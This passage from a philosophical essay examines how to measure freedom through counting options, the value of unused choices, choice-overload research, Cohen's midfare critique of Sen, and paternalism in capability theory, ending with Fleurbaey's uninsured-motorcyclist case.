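Together, these conditions imply that the set with more options always offers more freedom. For example, someone might get to work by bus, train, car or bicycle. By the first condition, having only the bus offers the same freedom as having only the car. Adding the train to both preserves this equality, so {bus, train} offers the same freedom as {car, train}. Having only the train also offers the same freedom as having only the bicycle, and adding the car to both shows that {car, train} offers the same freedom as {car, bicycle}. So {bus, train} and {car, bicycle} offer the same freedom, and similar steps show that any two sets of equal size do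 too.

Larger sets must then rank higher. By the second condition, {bus, train} offers more freedom than {bus}. If we add the car to both, {bus, train, car} offers more than {bus, car}. Since all two-option sets offer the same freedom, any three options offer more than any two, and the same argument extends to sets of any size.

Sen objects to measuring freedom by counting options, because someone choosing between three dreadful options doesn't seem to have as much freedom as someone choosing between three excellent ones. By that rule, a patient who can have only leeches or arsenic has more freedom than one who can have only an effective antibiotic, and offering the first patient another poison would increase her freedom further. Empowerment, a machine-learning measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, likewise doesn't depend on whether those states are good.

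A defender of counting could reply that it measures only how much freedom someone has, and that the leeches and arsenic give the patient a lot of worthless freedom. This reply fits Sen's distinction between how free someone is and how much that freedom matters to her, but the defender must then give up any claim that more freedom, measured this way, makes her better off.

### Which condition does the work

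Foster tests the theorem by weakening its conditions. If we require only that adding a second option not reduce freedom, the only alternative to counting options is to say that every set offers the same freedom. If we also stop requiring that two sets keep their ranking when an option they share is removed, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, for example, a fourth way of getting to work would add no freedom.

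So the result depends mainly on the first condition. Foster thinks the condition makes sense for an observer who can't tell good options from bad ones, because she has little besides the number of options to judge by. But we usually know something about what people prefer. Anyone who accepts the condition has to explain why a person whose only option is a good job is no freer than one whose only option is a terrible job.

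Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu considered a rule that combines counting with quality. It first compares the best options in two sets and uses the number of options only to break ties. The rule gives unused options limited value, since a consumer who keeps her favourite and loses the rest is worse off, but no number of extra options could make up for even a slightly worse favourite.

Rules that trade quality against quantity more evenly can give odd results. In an example from Foster, set A has three options, the best with a quality of 7, and set B has four options, the best with a quality of 5. If we score each set by averaging the quality of its best option and its number of options, A scores 5 and B scores 4.5. Adding the same option, with a quality of 8, to both sets raises A to 6 and B to 6.5. B now ranks higher because the two sets have the same best option and B has more options.

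Uncertainty about tastes can also lead to ranking sets of options by their size. Suppose a person's favourite of three options will be worth 3 to her, her second choice 2 and her last choice 1, and that every order of preference is equally likely. One option is worth 2 on average. Two are worth about 2.67, because there is a two-thirds chance that they include her favourite. All three are worth 3. More options are always better, and only their number matters, as in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking.

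Foster (1993) shows in *Notes on Effective Freedom* that a single approach can lead either to valuing a set of options by its best option alone (elementary evaluation) or to counting the options, depending on which tastes the person might have. Someone who knows exactly what she wants needs only her favourite option, while someone who might want anything benefits from every extra one. A government that knows nothing about people's tastes may therefore count their options even if it cares only about what they go on to achieve.

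### Arguments for value beyond use

What Carter calls the non-specific value of freedom doesn't depend on what the options are, but freedom can still have this value because options are useful. Money is useful even to someone who doesn't know what she will buy, and options can be useful in the same way to people who don't know what they will need. A society might also allow many ways of living because nobody can predict which will turn out well.

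A functionings view can explain this kind of non-specific value, since it comes from the good things that options may lead to. Counting options measures this value when every taste is equally likely, and the value shrinks as people learn more. Carter can reply that nobody will ever know enough for it to disappear. That is a strong reason for governments to protect freedom in general, but it doesn't show that an option has value if it would in fact never be useful.

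In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka gives a reason to value unused options that doesn't depend on uncertainty. He thinks that being an agent, someone who makes a difference to how the world goes, is good in itself, and that choosing from more options makes a person more of an agent. A woman who becomes a nurse when nine other careers are open to her makes it the case that she is a nurse, and also that she isn't a lawyer, a farmer or a pilot. If nursing had been her only option, she would not have been responsible for those other facts. On Hurka's view, the nine careers she turned down add something to her life.

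This explains why choosing a career can seem more valuable than being assigned the same one. But refusing an option is not always much of an achievement. A shopper who picks one biscuit from a shelf of fifty has turned down forty-nine, but is hardly more of an agent for it. Hurka's argument is more convincing when the options differ in ways people care about, and identifying those cases again requires judging what the options are worth.

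The argument also gives value to turning options down. Since that is something a person does, someone who aims at functionings can accept the argument by treating choice as a functioning. But an option the nurse has never heard of would add nothing, because she can't turn it down.

Vallentyne finds it implausible that opportunities are valuable only for the functionings they make possible. He thinks freedom sometimes matters for its own sake, especially when what happens depends on the person's will, and that the value of a set of options should reflect this. He leaves open how much weight such freedom should get. Even a small weight would be reason to reject elementary evaluation, because losing that freedom would then be a loss to a person however well her life went afterwards.

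### The costs of more choice

Gerald Dworkin (1982), in *Is More Choice Better than Less?*, argues that an extra option can make a person worse off even if she is free to ignore it. Finding out about options takes time and effort, and choosing between them can be distressing. Other people may also pressure her to choose a particular way, or blame her for what she decides.

An option can burden people even when they turn it down. Before a prenatal test for a genetic condition existed, for example, nobody could hold parents responsible for not taking it. Once a clinic offers the test, parents who decline have made a decision, and they may have to defend it to relatives or to themselves.

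Options can also be dangerous when other people know about them. A shop assistant who can open the safe is a better target for a robber than one who can't, so many shops put up a sign saying that staff have no key.

How much an option is worth depends on who will choose and how well. Suppose engineering is worth 10 to Jill and teaching is worth 4. If she chooses, having both careers open is worth 10, because she will pick engineering. If someone draws her career at random, the same two options are worth 7 on average. If an enemy chooses for her, they are worth 4, and she would be better off if teaching were unavailable. Foster uses random draws and enemies to make the general point that a larger set of options is sure to be at least as good as a smaller one it contains only for someone who controls the choice and makes it well.

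People don't always choose well for themselves either. The blog post *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) quotes the philosopher's example of Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina, who have the same four options every night for a week. They can work on job applications, logic problems or essays, or go out drinking with friends. Both would love to go out but have decided that their deadlines matter more. Regina usually manages to stay in, and Willy usually doesn't.

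Suppose a night's work is worth 10, a night out is worth 2, and Willy gives in on three nights out of four. His evenings are then worth 4 on average, and he would gain 6 a night if the bar closed. Regina would gain nothing from the closure if she never gave in. Their options are identical, so we can't distinguish Willy from Regina by counting them or by looking at the best one. Dekel and colleagues account for people like Willy by allowing that a person sometimes prefers a smaller set of options that commits her to a course of action.

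Psychologists have tested whether having many options puts people off choosing, an effect they call choice overload. For *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. Sixty per cent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

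Later studies suggest that this result is far from typical. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. On average, people offered many options did worse than people offered few by 0.02 standard deviations (d = 0.02), and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. If results followed a bell curve, a random person from the large-choice group would do worse than a random person from the small-choice group about 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the number of options made no difference.

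Results varied widely around the average, with some experiments finding overload and others finding that people did better with more options. In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results and found that overload was more likely when options were complex, the task was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted. It also depended on whether people were trying to make a decision or just browsing. Much of this research concerns small purchases, so it can't show how people cope with choosing a career or a medical treatment. It does give good reason to doubt that more choice usually harms people.

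Being unsure what one wants therefore makes flexibility valuable, as it does for Jill, but it also makes overload more likely. Flexibility helps Jill because she finds out what she prefers before she has to choose. If she had to choose while still unsure, having engineering and teaching open would be worth only 6.5, because teaching would be the better of the two. Accountancy would then be her best option, at 7, although it added nothing when she could wait. A college that wants students like Jill to benefit from a wide choice of careers should therefore let them try a few before they commit.

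### What a functionings view has to deny

All these drawbacks affect how people's lives go, so a functionings view can take them into account. It can also explain why options are worth keeping when tastes may change, and why some people are better off with fewer options. A capability theorist can accept the same facts and say that the drawbacks sometimes outweigh the value of having more options. The two views differ only over an option that would never be useful to anyone and whose loss nobody would mind or even notice.

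Realistic examples that isolate the value of an unused option are hard to find, because people who object to losing an option they would never have used often object to how they lost it. Suppose Jill would have become a teacher whatever happened. She has a serious complaint if the government bans women from engineering, but a much weaker one if she loses the same option because a flood closes the only engineering college nearby. The ban is objectionable mainly because it treats women as unfit to decide for themselves or to do the work. This fits Gerald Dworkin's conclusion that being recognised as capable of choosing has intrinsic value, while having more choices does not.

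A functionings view has to say that the flood didn't make Jill's life worse, provided it affected nothing else she cared about. That seems right to many people. It would seem less plausible if the flood had closed every career except teaching, because she could no longer choose her career. Someone who counts choosing as one of the functionings in a good life can say that Jill has lost that functioning, even though she is doing the job she would have picked. But if she could still choose between several careers she cared about, a functionings view has to say that she would be no better off with one more option that she never knew about and would never have wanted.

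## Whether benefits received without choosing them count

A person can also benefit without having had a choice. A baby becomes well nourished because her mother feeds her, although she could not have arranged this herself. If a government drains a marsh and the mosquitoes disappear, residents who never heard of the plan stop catching malaria. In *Equality of What?* (1993), which shares its title with Sen's 1979 lecture, G. A. Cohen uses cases like these to argue that Sen's approach leaves out part of what goods do for people.

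### Midfare

Cohen agrees with Sen that we should measure something between the goods a person has and the satisfaction she gets from them, rather than either one. Milk, for example, does more for a baby than please her, and pleasing her isn't the only reason to give it to her.

But Cohen thinks "capability" is the wrong name for it. A person's capabilities are what she can do with her goods, and her functionings, as he reads the word, are what she does with them. What the goods do for her is a wider category than either, and Cohen calls it "midfare" because it lies midway between goods and welfare.

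Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, divides midfare into three parts. Food can give a woman the chance to eat, it can nourish her when she takes that chance, and it can nourish her through a drip while she is unconscious. Cohen complains that Sen ignores the third part. Healthy adults also get such benefits, for instance from sunlight.

This is partly a dispute about words. Sen counts states as well as activities as functionings, so a baby who is well nourished has that functioning, no matter who fed her. It is much harder to say that she has the capability, if a capability is something she can use. Cohen calls Sen's picture of well-being "athletic" because it seems to imply that people's lives go well only through their own exertions. Philip Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, similarly describes the charge as being that, on a literal reading of Sen, people who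 fare well materially must do so through active choice and effort.

Sen complains that midfare can't distinguish a rich person who fasts from a poor person who starves. Begon finds this uncharitable because midfare includes capabilities. Cohen himself proposes equal access to advantage, which requires that nobody lack something urgently desirable through no fault of their own. A baby with enough milk meets this test even though someone else provided the milk.

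His objection leaves capability theorists with two unattractive choices. If they say freedom requires control, they seem to ignore everything people receive passively. If they say it doesn't, they have to call people free because of events they had no part in.

### Getting what one would choose

Sen replied in 1993 that "athleticism was never intended" and that words such as "achieving" had misled Cohen. He thinks choosing for oneself is an important part of living freely, but that a person can also become freer by getting what she would have chosen, even if somebody else arranges it. The residents near the marsh would choose to live without malaria, so on Sen's view draining it makes them freer.

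A benefit that a person receives without choosing it can plausibly add to her freedom when somebody provides it because she prefers it. Suppose a surgeon treats an unconscious woman and uses the method he knows she prefers. Begon, following Pettit, counts this as control because the surgeon would have used another method if she had preferred that one. If he instead uses the same method on everyone and it happens to suit her, her preference makes no difference, yet Sen could still call her freer.

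Cohen and Begon find this use of the word odd, and they have a point. A farmer who hopes for rain is better off when it falls. A good harvest may later give her more choices, but getting the rain isn't an exercise of her freedom.

Vallentyne defends counting benefits that people receive without choosing them as a kind of freedom. Two people might have lost all ability to influence what happens to them, while others will meet all of the first person's basic needs and none of the second's. Vallentyne thinks this difference must matter to justice, so control can't be all that matters. He says the first person has "effective freedom" to be nourished, though he admits that "freedom" is a misleading word for prospects that depend on other people's wills.

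His example shows that passive benefits matter, as Cohen argued, but not that they matter as freedom. We don't need to think of the food as an opportunity to see why going without it is bad for the second person.

Sen's reply adds something when a person would refuse the benefit. If a patient has left written instructions not to be fed by tube and her doctors do it anyway, the tube still nourishes her, so she gains in one part of midfare. But she is not getting what she would choose, and on Sen's view that counts against calling her freer. A newborn has left no instructions and has no opinion about food. An evaluator can ask what the baby would choose if she were older and well informed, but he is then relying mostly on his own idea of what is good for babies.

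### Endorsement

Olsaretti (2005), in *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*, argues that a functioning improves a person's life only if she endorses it. People are most likely to endorse what they freely choose, and they are better placed to choose something freely if they can also go without it. Options are therefore valuable because they help people endorse their lives. A resident can endorse living without malaria even though she never chose it, so Olsaretti can say that draining the marsh improves her life.

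*Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* starts from Olsaretti's claim that people are unlikely to endorse well-being that someone forces on them, and concludes that there is normally a reason to protect people's freedom to act against their own well-being. Olsaretti's claim is about psychology, and it has exceptions. A driver who resented the first seat-belt law may now be glad to wear her belt. The reason to protect this freedom is weaker wherever people come to approve of what they once had to do.

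Begon's main objection concerns the meaning of "endorse". Olsaretti requires only that nobody force a functioning on a person, not that she reflect on it or choose it. But someone can bypass a person's will without forcing her. Suppose a health ministry could hypnotise smokers out of all desire to smoke. They would then give up cigarettes willingly. If hypnosis worked more reliably than letting them choose, Olsaretti's argument would no longer give the ministry a reason to leave the choice open.

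Olsaretti answers a similar worry about force by saying that we lack the information to identify who would eventually endorse what someone forced on them. Begon and Carter both consider this poor protection, since it would disappear once officials had that information. Opponents of paternalism want a reason that would restrain even a well-informed official.

A stricter test could require people to think critically about a functioning before they count as endorsing it. The hypnotised smokers would then fail the test, but so would the baby, who can't think critically about milk. Applying the test only to people capable of reflection seems reasonable, but it means that something other than endorsement makes the milk good for the baby, as Cohen would expect.

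### Control as the aim of policy

In her own reply, Begon accepts that people can benefit from things they had no part in bringing about, but she denies that this settles what a government should promote. In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), Cohen distinguishes two values in the successful exercise of freedom: that the world fits a person's will, and that she is the one who makes it fit. He says the second sometimes doesn't matter much, but Begon thinks it matters a great deal in politics. For example, a couple delighted to have the two children they hoped for may still be appalled to learn that a ministry had arranged it without asking them.

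For a person to have control, in Begon's sense, her preferences must determine the outcome and meet three conditions, one of which is that she forms them by a sound procedure. Begon adapts this condition from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of voluntary choice. It requires that nobody coerces her, that she knows the relevant facts, that her emotions don't cloud her judgement, that her reasoning isn't mistaken, and that she has considered the matter carefully. The hypnotised smokers don't have control, because the ministry produced their preference by hypnosis, which isn't a sound procedure.

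For someone to have a capability, her preference must also determine the outcome, whatever she prefers. She has the capability to be nourished only if she can choose to fast as well as to eat. A government that let people decide about their health only if they chose to be healthy would not be giving them control over it.

Finally, her control must not depend on anyone else's permission. Begon takes this condition, like the previous one, from Pettit, who imagines a benevolent ruler spending his own fortune on his country's hospitals and schools. His subjects can get treatment as long as he is in the mood to provide it. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* describes a wife who can do as she likes only because she happens to have a permissive husband. Sen, by contrast, thinks a disabled person who relies on volunteers can have the capability to go out.

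These conditions are demanding, since few people are calm, well informed and free of mistakes when they choose a job or a husband. An official who wanted to overrule them could nearly always find a flaw in how they decided. Begon's first condition therefore has to be fairly easy to meet, or it will allow the paternalism she wants to exclude.

Vallentyne objects to the last condition because he thinks access that depends on a favour still has value. If one town has a hospital that its ruler could close and another has no hospital, neither has secure access to treatment, but people in the first town have a much better chance of recovering from an illness. He grants that access may be far more valuable when it doesn't depend on a favour, but he thinks this is a reason to give such access more weight when comparing people's opportunities, not to leave the other kind out.

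Begon can still support eliminating malaria. She agrees with Cohen that living in a malaria-free place is not itself a capability, since residents don't control whether the disease is there. But nobody in a malarial district has a secure capability for good health, so removing the disease is a means of giving people control. Food also gives people more control. A woman who no longer fears starvation can leave a job she hates, and a well-fed person can think more clearly about what to do next.

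This argument covers the baby, who will grow up to make choices, but not a patient who will never again make or influence a decision. Keeping her warm and nourished won't give her more control, although it may carry out wishes she expressed earlier. If she never expressed any, Begon's argument gives the government no reason to look after her, but most people think there is one. So control can't be a government's only aim. Begon allows for other aims, because she takes no position on whether capability theorists should also care about well-being for its own sake.

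### Who decides about the marsh

A health service can offer each resident mosquito nets and tablets and let her decide whether to use them, but draining a marsh affects everyone who lives beside it. If one resident could veto the plan, her preference would determine everyone's surroundings and nobody else would have any control. Begon concludes that the people affected should decide together, with each person's preference counting equally. She calls their power to do so a "collective capability".

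She goes further than Pettit in wanting this power to cover the conditions in which people choose. If the benevolent ruler handed his hospitals to an independent body and gave up all influence over it, Pettit would consider the citizens free in this respect, because the ruler could no longer take treatment away from them. Begon thinks they would still lack something important, since they had no say in whether to have the hospitals. In her view, the government should consult them on the general direction of healthcare, though they need not vote on every detail, which few of them have the time or expertise to follow.

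Begon argues that people should be asked whether they want to be rid of malaria, even if the answer seems obvious, because asking respects them as people who can make decisions. A government that drains a malarial marsh for the residents' own good, without consulting them, insults even those who would have agreed. Residents who vote and lose are disappointed, but nobody has treated them as unfit to decide. Unlike getting rid of malaria, some changes to people's surroundings remove something that many of them value. Industrialising a stretch of countryside, for example, may bring jobs but end some people's chance to live close to nature.

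An individual has very little control over a collective decision. If 1,001 people vote, one person's vote has about a 1 in 40 chance of deciding the result when everyone else is equally likely to vote either way. With ten million voters the chance is about 1 in 4,000, and it is far smaller when one side has a clear lead. Begon accepts that each person's influence is slight, but says the point of control is respect, not getting one's preferred outcome.

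This is a sensible defence of voting, but it makes "control" an awkward word for what each voter has. Someone on the winning side gets what she wants but, like the farmer who hoped for rain, would almost certainly have got it without her vote. She did have the same say as everyone else, though, so a collective decision gives her equal standing more than control.

Begon also limits what a group may decide. The group should consist of the people affected, it should decide only what can't be left to individuals, and its members should keep some control over central parts of their own lives. She compares two vaccines against serious but rarely fatal diseases. Each vaccine works only if most people take it. The first has no side effects, so a collective decision to make it compulsory seems permissible. The second makes about half of those who take it infertile, so making it compulsory probably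 isn't permissible, because many people would lose all control over whether to have children. If a disease isn't contagious, nobody should have to be vaccinated against it, however deadly it is.

Leaving the decision to a vote may seriously harm the people a policy would protect. Suppose 520 residents vote to keep the marsh, because they fish there or don't want to pay for the work, and 480 vote to drain it. Malaria continues, and nets won't prevent every bite. Some of the 480 will fall ill although they voted to drain the marsh. So will small children, who are among the people most likely to die of the disease. They can't vote, and their parents may be among the 520.

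Begon's own limits could rule out this result. She suggests that a group arguably can't choose to have no public health service, because lack of healthcare would severely restrict people's control over many parts of their lives. Severe malaria does the same, and death ends that control. If her reasoning extends to the marsh, the residents may decide how to get rid of malaria and who will pay, but not whether to keep it. They would then have less to decide than her principle of collective control first seemed to give them. If her reasoning doesn't extend to the marsh, a majority may expose everyone else's children to a deadly disease as long as the vote was fair.

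People can also die while waiting for a vote, but acting without one is paternalistic only if it comes from distrust of their judgement. Begon applies this to how we should treat future generations, whom nobody can consult. Curing cancer for the sake of people alive now would remove an option from later generations without insulting them, but it would be insulting to fire all the remaining fossil fuels into space because we don't trust our descendants with them. Similarly, an official who sprays the marsh during an outbreak because there is no time to ask need not distrust anyone's judgement. The spray will wear off, and the residents can still vote on whether to drain the marsh.

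## When capability theorists secure functionings directly

Defenders of capabilities make exceptions for children and some adults. They agree with parents who want their child to be healthy, not just to have the option. A six-year-old who lives beside a malarial marsh, for example, has no vote on whether to drain it, and her parents don't let her decide whether to sleep under a mosquito net.

Claassen considers a government paternalist to the extent that it promotes a functioning instead of the corresponding capability. Capability theorists usually say they would promote functionings only in exceptional cases. Claassen tests this claim by examining Nussbaum's statements about her exceptions, from which he derives five categories of functionings promotion.

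Nussbaum's position has changed. According to Begon, in 2000 she was willing to promote four functionings directly, even for adults: health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason (the ability to reflect critically on how to live). In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum rejects the proposal, which she attributes to Arneson, that governments should make people live healthily, and she names dignity as her one exception. But she also supports compulsory schooling, lets surrogates act for people who can't choose, and would prohibit slavery even for those who agree to it. Her reasons for these policies differ, and how far each policy extends depends on the reason for it.

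### Children

Nussbaum defends compulsory education as a "necessary prelude to adult capability". Her reason draws on a distinction between internal capabilities, which are a person's own developed abilities, such as being able to read, and combined capabilities, which are those abilities together with circumstances that let her use them. Combined capabilities are what Sen means by capabilities. A government can provide the circumstances by opening a library. It can't provide the ability in the same way because, as Nussbaum notes, people typically acquire an internal capability by functioning in some way. A child learns to read by reading. If her school makes lessons optional and she skips them all to play, she will grow up unable to read the library's books.

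Schooling is therefore a functioning that governments secure for the sake of later capabilities. That justifies requiring children to learn only abilities that matter enough, such as literacy and basic mathematics. Nussbaum's example of an ability that doesn't matter enough is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. The justification also ends when the child grows up, since an adult who can read but never opens a book already has the capability.

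Preparing for adulthood can't be the only reason to secure children's functionings. A boy with an incurable illness may not live to be ten, but nobody would let him decide whether to eat or take painkillers. He needs food and relief now, and he is too young to judge the consequences of refusing them. A capability theorist has to accept that being nourished and free from pain is good for him in itself, as Arneson would say.

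Making school compulsory can also harm a poor family. Nussbaum mentions parents in the Indian state of Gujarat who may feel they need to keep their children out of school, and treats this as a conflict between capabilities. If a family depends on a child's wages, fining the parents would secure her education but put her food at risk. A free school meal would help with both.

### Adults who cannot decide for themselves

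Nussbaum wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, up to the same threshold, with more help for those who need it. Her example in her Tanner Lectures is American schools (Nussbaum, 2003). In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts let Cambridge exclude John Watson, who had a mental disability, because his appearance and behaviour disturbed other children. Eighty years later, a federal court in Washington ruled in favour of a group of excluded children and held that a shortage of money must not affect disabled children more than others. Federal law now requires a written education plan for each disabled child.

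Individual plans make sense because people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in what they are able to learn and decide. For the same reason, a carer should take over only the decisions that a particular person can't make even with help.

When people can't make a particular kind of decision at all, Nussbaum proposes that a surrogate exercise the relevant capability for them. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), she applies this to political rights, so that a guardian could vote on behalf of someone who can't form a view about the candidates.

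Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, argue that people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason cannot vote through a guardian, because a vote expresses a judgement and the judgement would be the guardian's. The right to vote also includes the right to vote badly, but a guardian who backed a charming candidate with harmful policies would fail in his duty to protect the person's interests. They add that nobody thinks we insult twelve-year-olds by denying them surrogate votes, although a twelve-year-old understands far more about politics than these people do.

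The point about voting badly applies outside politics too. A capability includes the freedom not to use it, but a guardian who has to act in someone's interests can't withhold dinner from her just because other people are free to fast. He can give her nourishment, safety and company, which are functionings. Wasserman and McMahan report that Harry Brighouse and Fleurbaey take a similar view of elections. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent the interests of people who can't assess their own, but they regard this as excluding those people from the vote, not as letting them use it.

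None of this justifies a guardian deciding for someone who can say what she wants. *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all*, a reply to Nussbaum, notes that her emphasis on guardianship is a challenge for disability studies, which tends to stress disabled people's self-representation.

A woman with advanced dementia may be as dependent as a small child, but unlike the child she has lived by her own views. If she can no longer make decisions about food, her carers should make sure she eats. If she was a vegetarian for sixty years, they also have a reason to give her vegetarian food. Her future capabilities do little to explain why they should feed her, because she won't recover the ones she has lost. Nussbaum would still give her a full set of entitlements as long as she is capable of "at least some sort of active striving". But Nussbaum doesn't extend equal political entitlements to people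 in a permanent vegetative state, so anyone who thinks we should keep them clean and warm needs a reason from outside her theory.

### Choices that destroy later capabilities

Competent adults sometimes make choices that leave them with far fewer choices later. Begon reports that Nussbaum argued for banning genital cutting because it permanently removes a major capability, and that her earlier work applied the same reason to voluntary slavery, drug use and suicide.

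Nussbaum is more cautious in *Creating Capabilities*, where she treats hard drugs, organ sales and risky sports as matters of reasonable disagreement and would leave most such cases to the political process. She observes that existing compromises don't always make sense, since alcohol is legal and marijuana mostly isn't. She finds a ban on boxing without gloves plausible unless someone can show that losing this option would make people's lives incompatible with human dignity.

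Someone who cares only about capabilities can have a reason to interfere in these cases. Arneson might stop a man from taking a dangerous drug because his life would go badly if he took it. A capability theorist can argue instead that taking the drug would take away most of the man's later choices.

But protecting later capabilities can require very different kinds of interference. To prevent voluntary slavery, a court only has to refuse to enforce the contract when the slave wants to leave, whereas keeping someone healthy against her will may require injections, confinement and daily supervision. Nussbaum's ban on slavery therefore gives little support to compulsory medicine.

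### Dignity

Nussbaum explains her exception for dignity with an imaginary government that gives every citizen a penny. Officials respect anyone who pays it back and humiliate anyone who keeps it. Everyone has the opportunity to be respected, but Nussbaum thinks the arrangement is unacceptable because a government must actually treat people with respect. She argues that the whole list of capabilities depends on the idea of human dignity, so a government that sold respect would be ignoring its reason for providing the other capabilities.

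This exception is easier to accept than the others because it restricts officials and requires nothing of citizens. A clerk must be civil to a man claiming benefits even if the man has little respect for himself. Making people live in a dignified way, for example by forcing a hoarder to clear his flat, would be much more intrusive. Nussbaum admits that dignity is not a clear idea on its own, so an official might well confuse this with treating people with respect. But a duty to treat the hoarder with respect counts against forcing him to clear his flat.

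### Why the exceptions tend to expand

Claassen argues that some of his categories tend to expand, until promoting functionings is no longer the exception. This could happen when the aim is to protect later capabilities, because almost every functioning helps maintain some capability.

Suppose a health department is allowed to secure any functioning that adults need to keep running their own lives. It begins by treating tuberculosis. But smoking and bad diets also cause disabling illnesses, and loneliness may do so too. The department soon has grounds to supervise people's cigarettes, meals and friendships, and because some functionings are fertile, meaning that they promote others, it has a reason to start early. Compulsory schooling is less likely to expand in this way because it ends when children grow up.

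Claassen identifies three features of a capability theory that can limit the tendency: how high its thresholds are, how long its list of capabilities is, and how it treats people's responsibility for their own losses.

If officials may interfere only when someone is about to fall below a threshold, a lower threshold gives them fewer occasions to interfere. A smoker whose health falls from 9 to 6 out of ten crosses a threshold of 7 but not one of 3. A longer list of capabilities gives them more occasions. Suppose a risky choice has a 5 per cent chance of pushing someone below the threshold for each capability, and these chances are independent. Her chance of falling below at least one threshold is 14 per cent if the list has three capabilities and 40 per cent if it has ten. Responsibility also matters, because people who must restore any capability that someone throws away have a reason to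 stop her from throwing it away.

Nussbaum's list has ten capabilities, and she wants an "ample" threshold for each, so neither the length of the list nor the level of the thresholds does much to limit the interference her theory allows. Shortening the list or lowering the thresholds would reduce interference, but it would also reduce what a poor person can claim from her government.

Nielsen and Axelsen (2017), in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, discuss a related problem for anyone who thinks justice requires that everyone have enough. If the threshold is low, it is clear why everyone must reach it but not why inequalities above it don't matter. If it is high, the reverse is true. They sort capabilities into those related to physical needs, to acting as an agent and to living in a society, and propose separate thresholds for different capabilities because having enough means something different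 in each group.

A government could also set two thresholds for the same capability, a high one for what it must offer and a low one for what it may impose. The low one might be based on Sen's basic capabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as freedoms to do things necessary for survival and for escaping serious deprivation. Sen uses them as a cut-off for assessing poverty. A government could then provide excellent clinics without monitoring anyone's diet. Two thresholds are less help when a person's choice threatens her ability to make decisions, because even a very low threshold would protect that ability.

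### A patient who refuses surgery

Suppose Helen, who is fifty, has a slow-growing brain tumour that surgeons could remove at little risk. Without the operation, she will lose the ability to make decisions within two years, but she may live another twenty. She understands this and refuses, because her religion forbids surgery on the brain.

Nussbaum's reasons for exceptions conflict in Helen's case. Helen can still decide for herself, so nobody needs to decide for her. The strongest reason for operating is that her refusal will permanently destroy her practical reason and most of her other capabilities. Nussbaum's earlier view that health has value "independent of choice" also favours surgery, though her later rejection of compulsory healthy living counts against relying on it. Respect for Helen's dignity favours leaving her alone, since few things would be more humiliating for a lucid woman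 than being held down for an operation she has refused.

A low threshold and a short list would not protect Helen from interference, because almost any list would include the ability to reason. Of Claassen's three checks, only responsibility could protect her, if the theory allows her to answer for the consequences of her own decision.

After two years, Helen can no longer decide. If her doctors could operate once she became unable to refuse, her refusal would only have delayed the operation. Her earlier decision should therefore still settle whether they operate. Her carers should still keep her fed, safe and comfortable, since she never refused any of that. If she had instead never opened the hospital's letters, there would be no decision to respect, and the doctors could reasonably do what was best for her.

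### The anti-paternalist reply

An opponent of paternalism can accept most of Nussbaum's exceptions. Vaccinating a toddler doesn't show distrust of her judgement, because she has no judgement about vaccines. Requiring clerks to be civil doesn't override anyone's decision about their own life. The serious disagreement is about competent adults like Helen.

On Begon's view, the hospital must accept Helen's refusal if she reached it by a sound procedure. It may first take time to check that she is well informed and that nobody is pressuring her.

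Begon wants people to have control over their lives, but this doesn't justify operating on Helen to give her many more years of it. Begon values collective control as a form of respect, and the same reasoning applies to an individual. Respecting Helen's decisions is different from making sure that she makes as many as possible. A surgeon who operated so that she could make more decisions later would be overriding one of the most important she has ever made.

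This is a good answer for Helen, who has thought carefully about the operation. It is less convincing for a nineteen-year-old who is about to try a highly addictive drug at a party because his friends are watching. He has hardly thought about it, and addiction may distort his later decisions. Begon's conditions could justify stopping him that evening, but not supervising him for the rest of his life.

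### Who, what, how much and for how long

These arguments support different limits for different people:

| Who | Which functionings | Up to what level | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Children** | Education, health and safety | Enough to choose for themselves as adults, and a decent life in the meantime | Until they can make the decision in question |
| **Adults who can't make a particular decision, even with help** | Those the decision affects, in keeping with any views they held earlier | The same threshold as for everyone else, as far as possible | As long as they can't make it |
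| **Competent adults about to destroy their later capabilities** | Disputed: Nussbaum leaves most cases to politics, while Begon would respect a sound decision | At most, what they need to go on making decisions | On Begon's view, long enough to check that the decision is sound |
| **Everyone** | Respectful treatment by public institutions | Equal respect for all | Always |

The table doesn't cover the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to take over an adult's decision should have to prove that the adult can't make it, and should have to do so separately for each decision. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still be able to decide when he wants a bath.

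## What is owed to people who waste their options

If others may not take over a competent adult's decisions, some adults will lose nearly everything through their own choices. Someone who thinks people owe each other only opportunities seems bound to say that these adults have no further claim, however badly off they are, because they had a fair chance. Philosophers call this the harshness objection. They usually direct it at luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Luck egalitarians can therefore accept inequalities that people bring on themselves. The objection applies equally to capability theorists who hold people responsible for how they used the real options they had.

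Fleurbaey (1995) gives a well-known case in *Equal Opportunity or Equal Social Outcome?*. Bert, a motorcyclist, had a normal upbringing and owns a helmet, which the law requires him to wear, but he likes to feel the wind in his hair. One day he ignores his mother's warning and rides without it, and his careless riding causes a crash. He has no insurance and will die without an operation he can't afford. If justice requires only equal opportunities, nobody owes him the operation, but Fleurbaey points out that hospitals treat even injured criminals.

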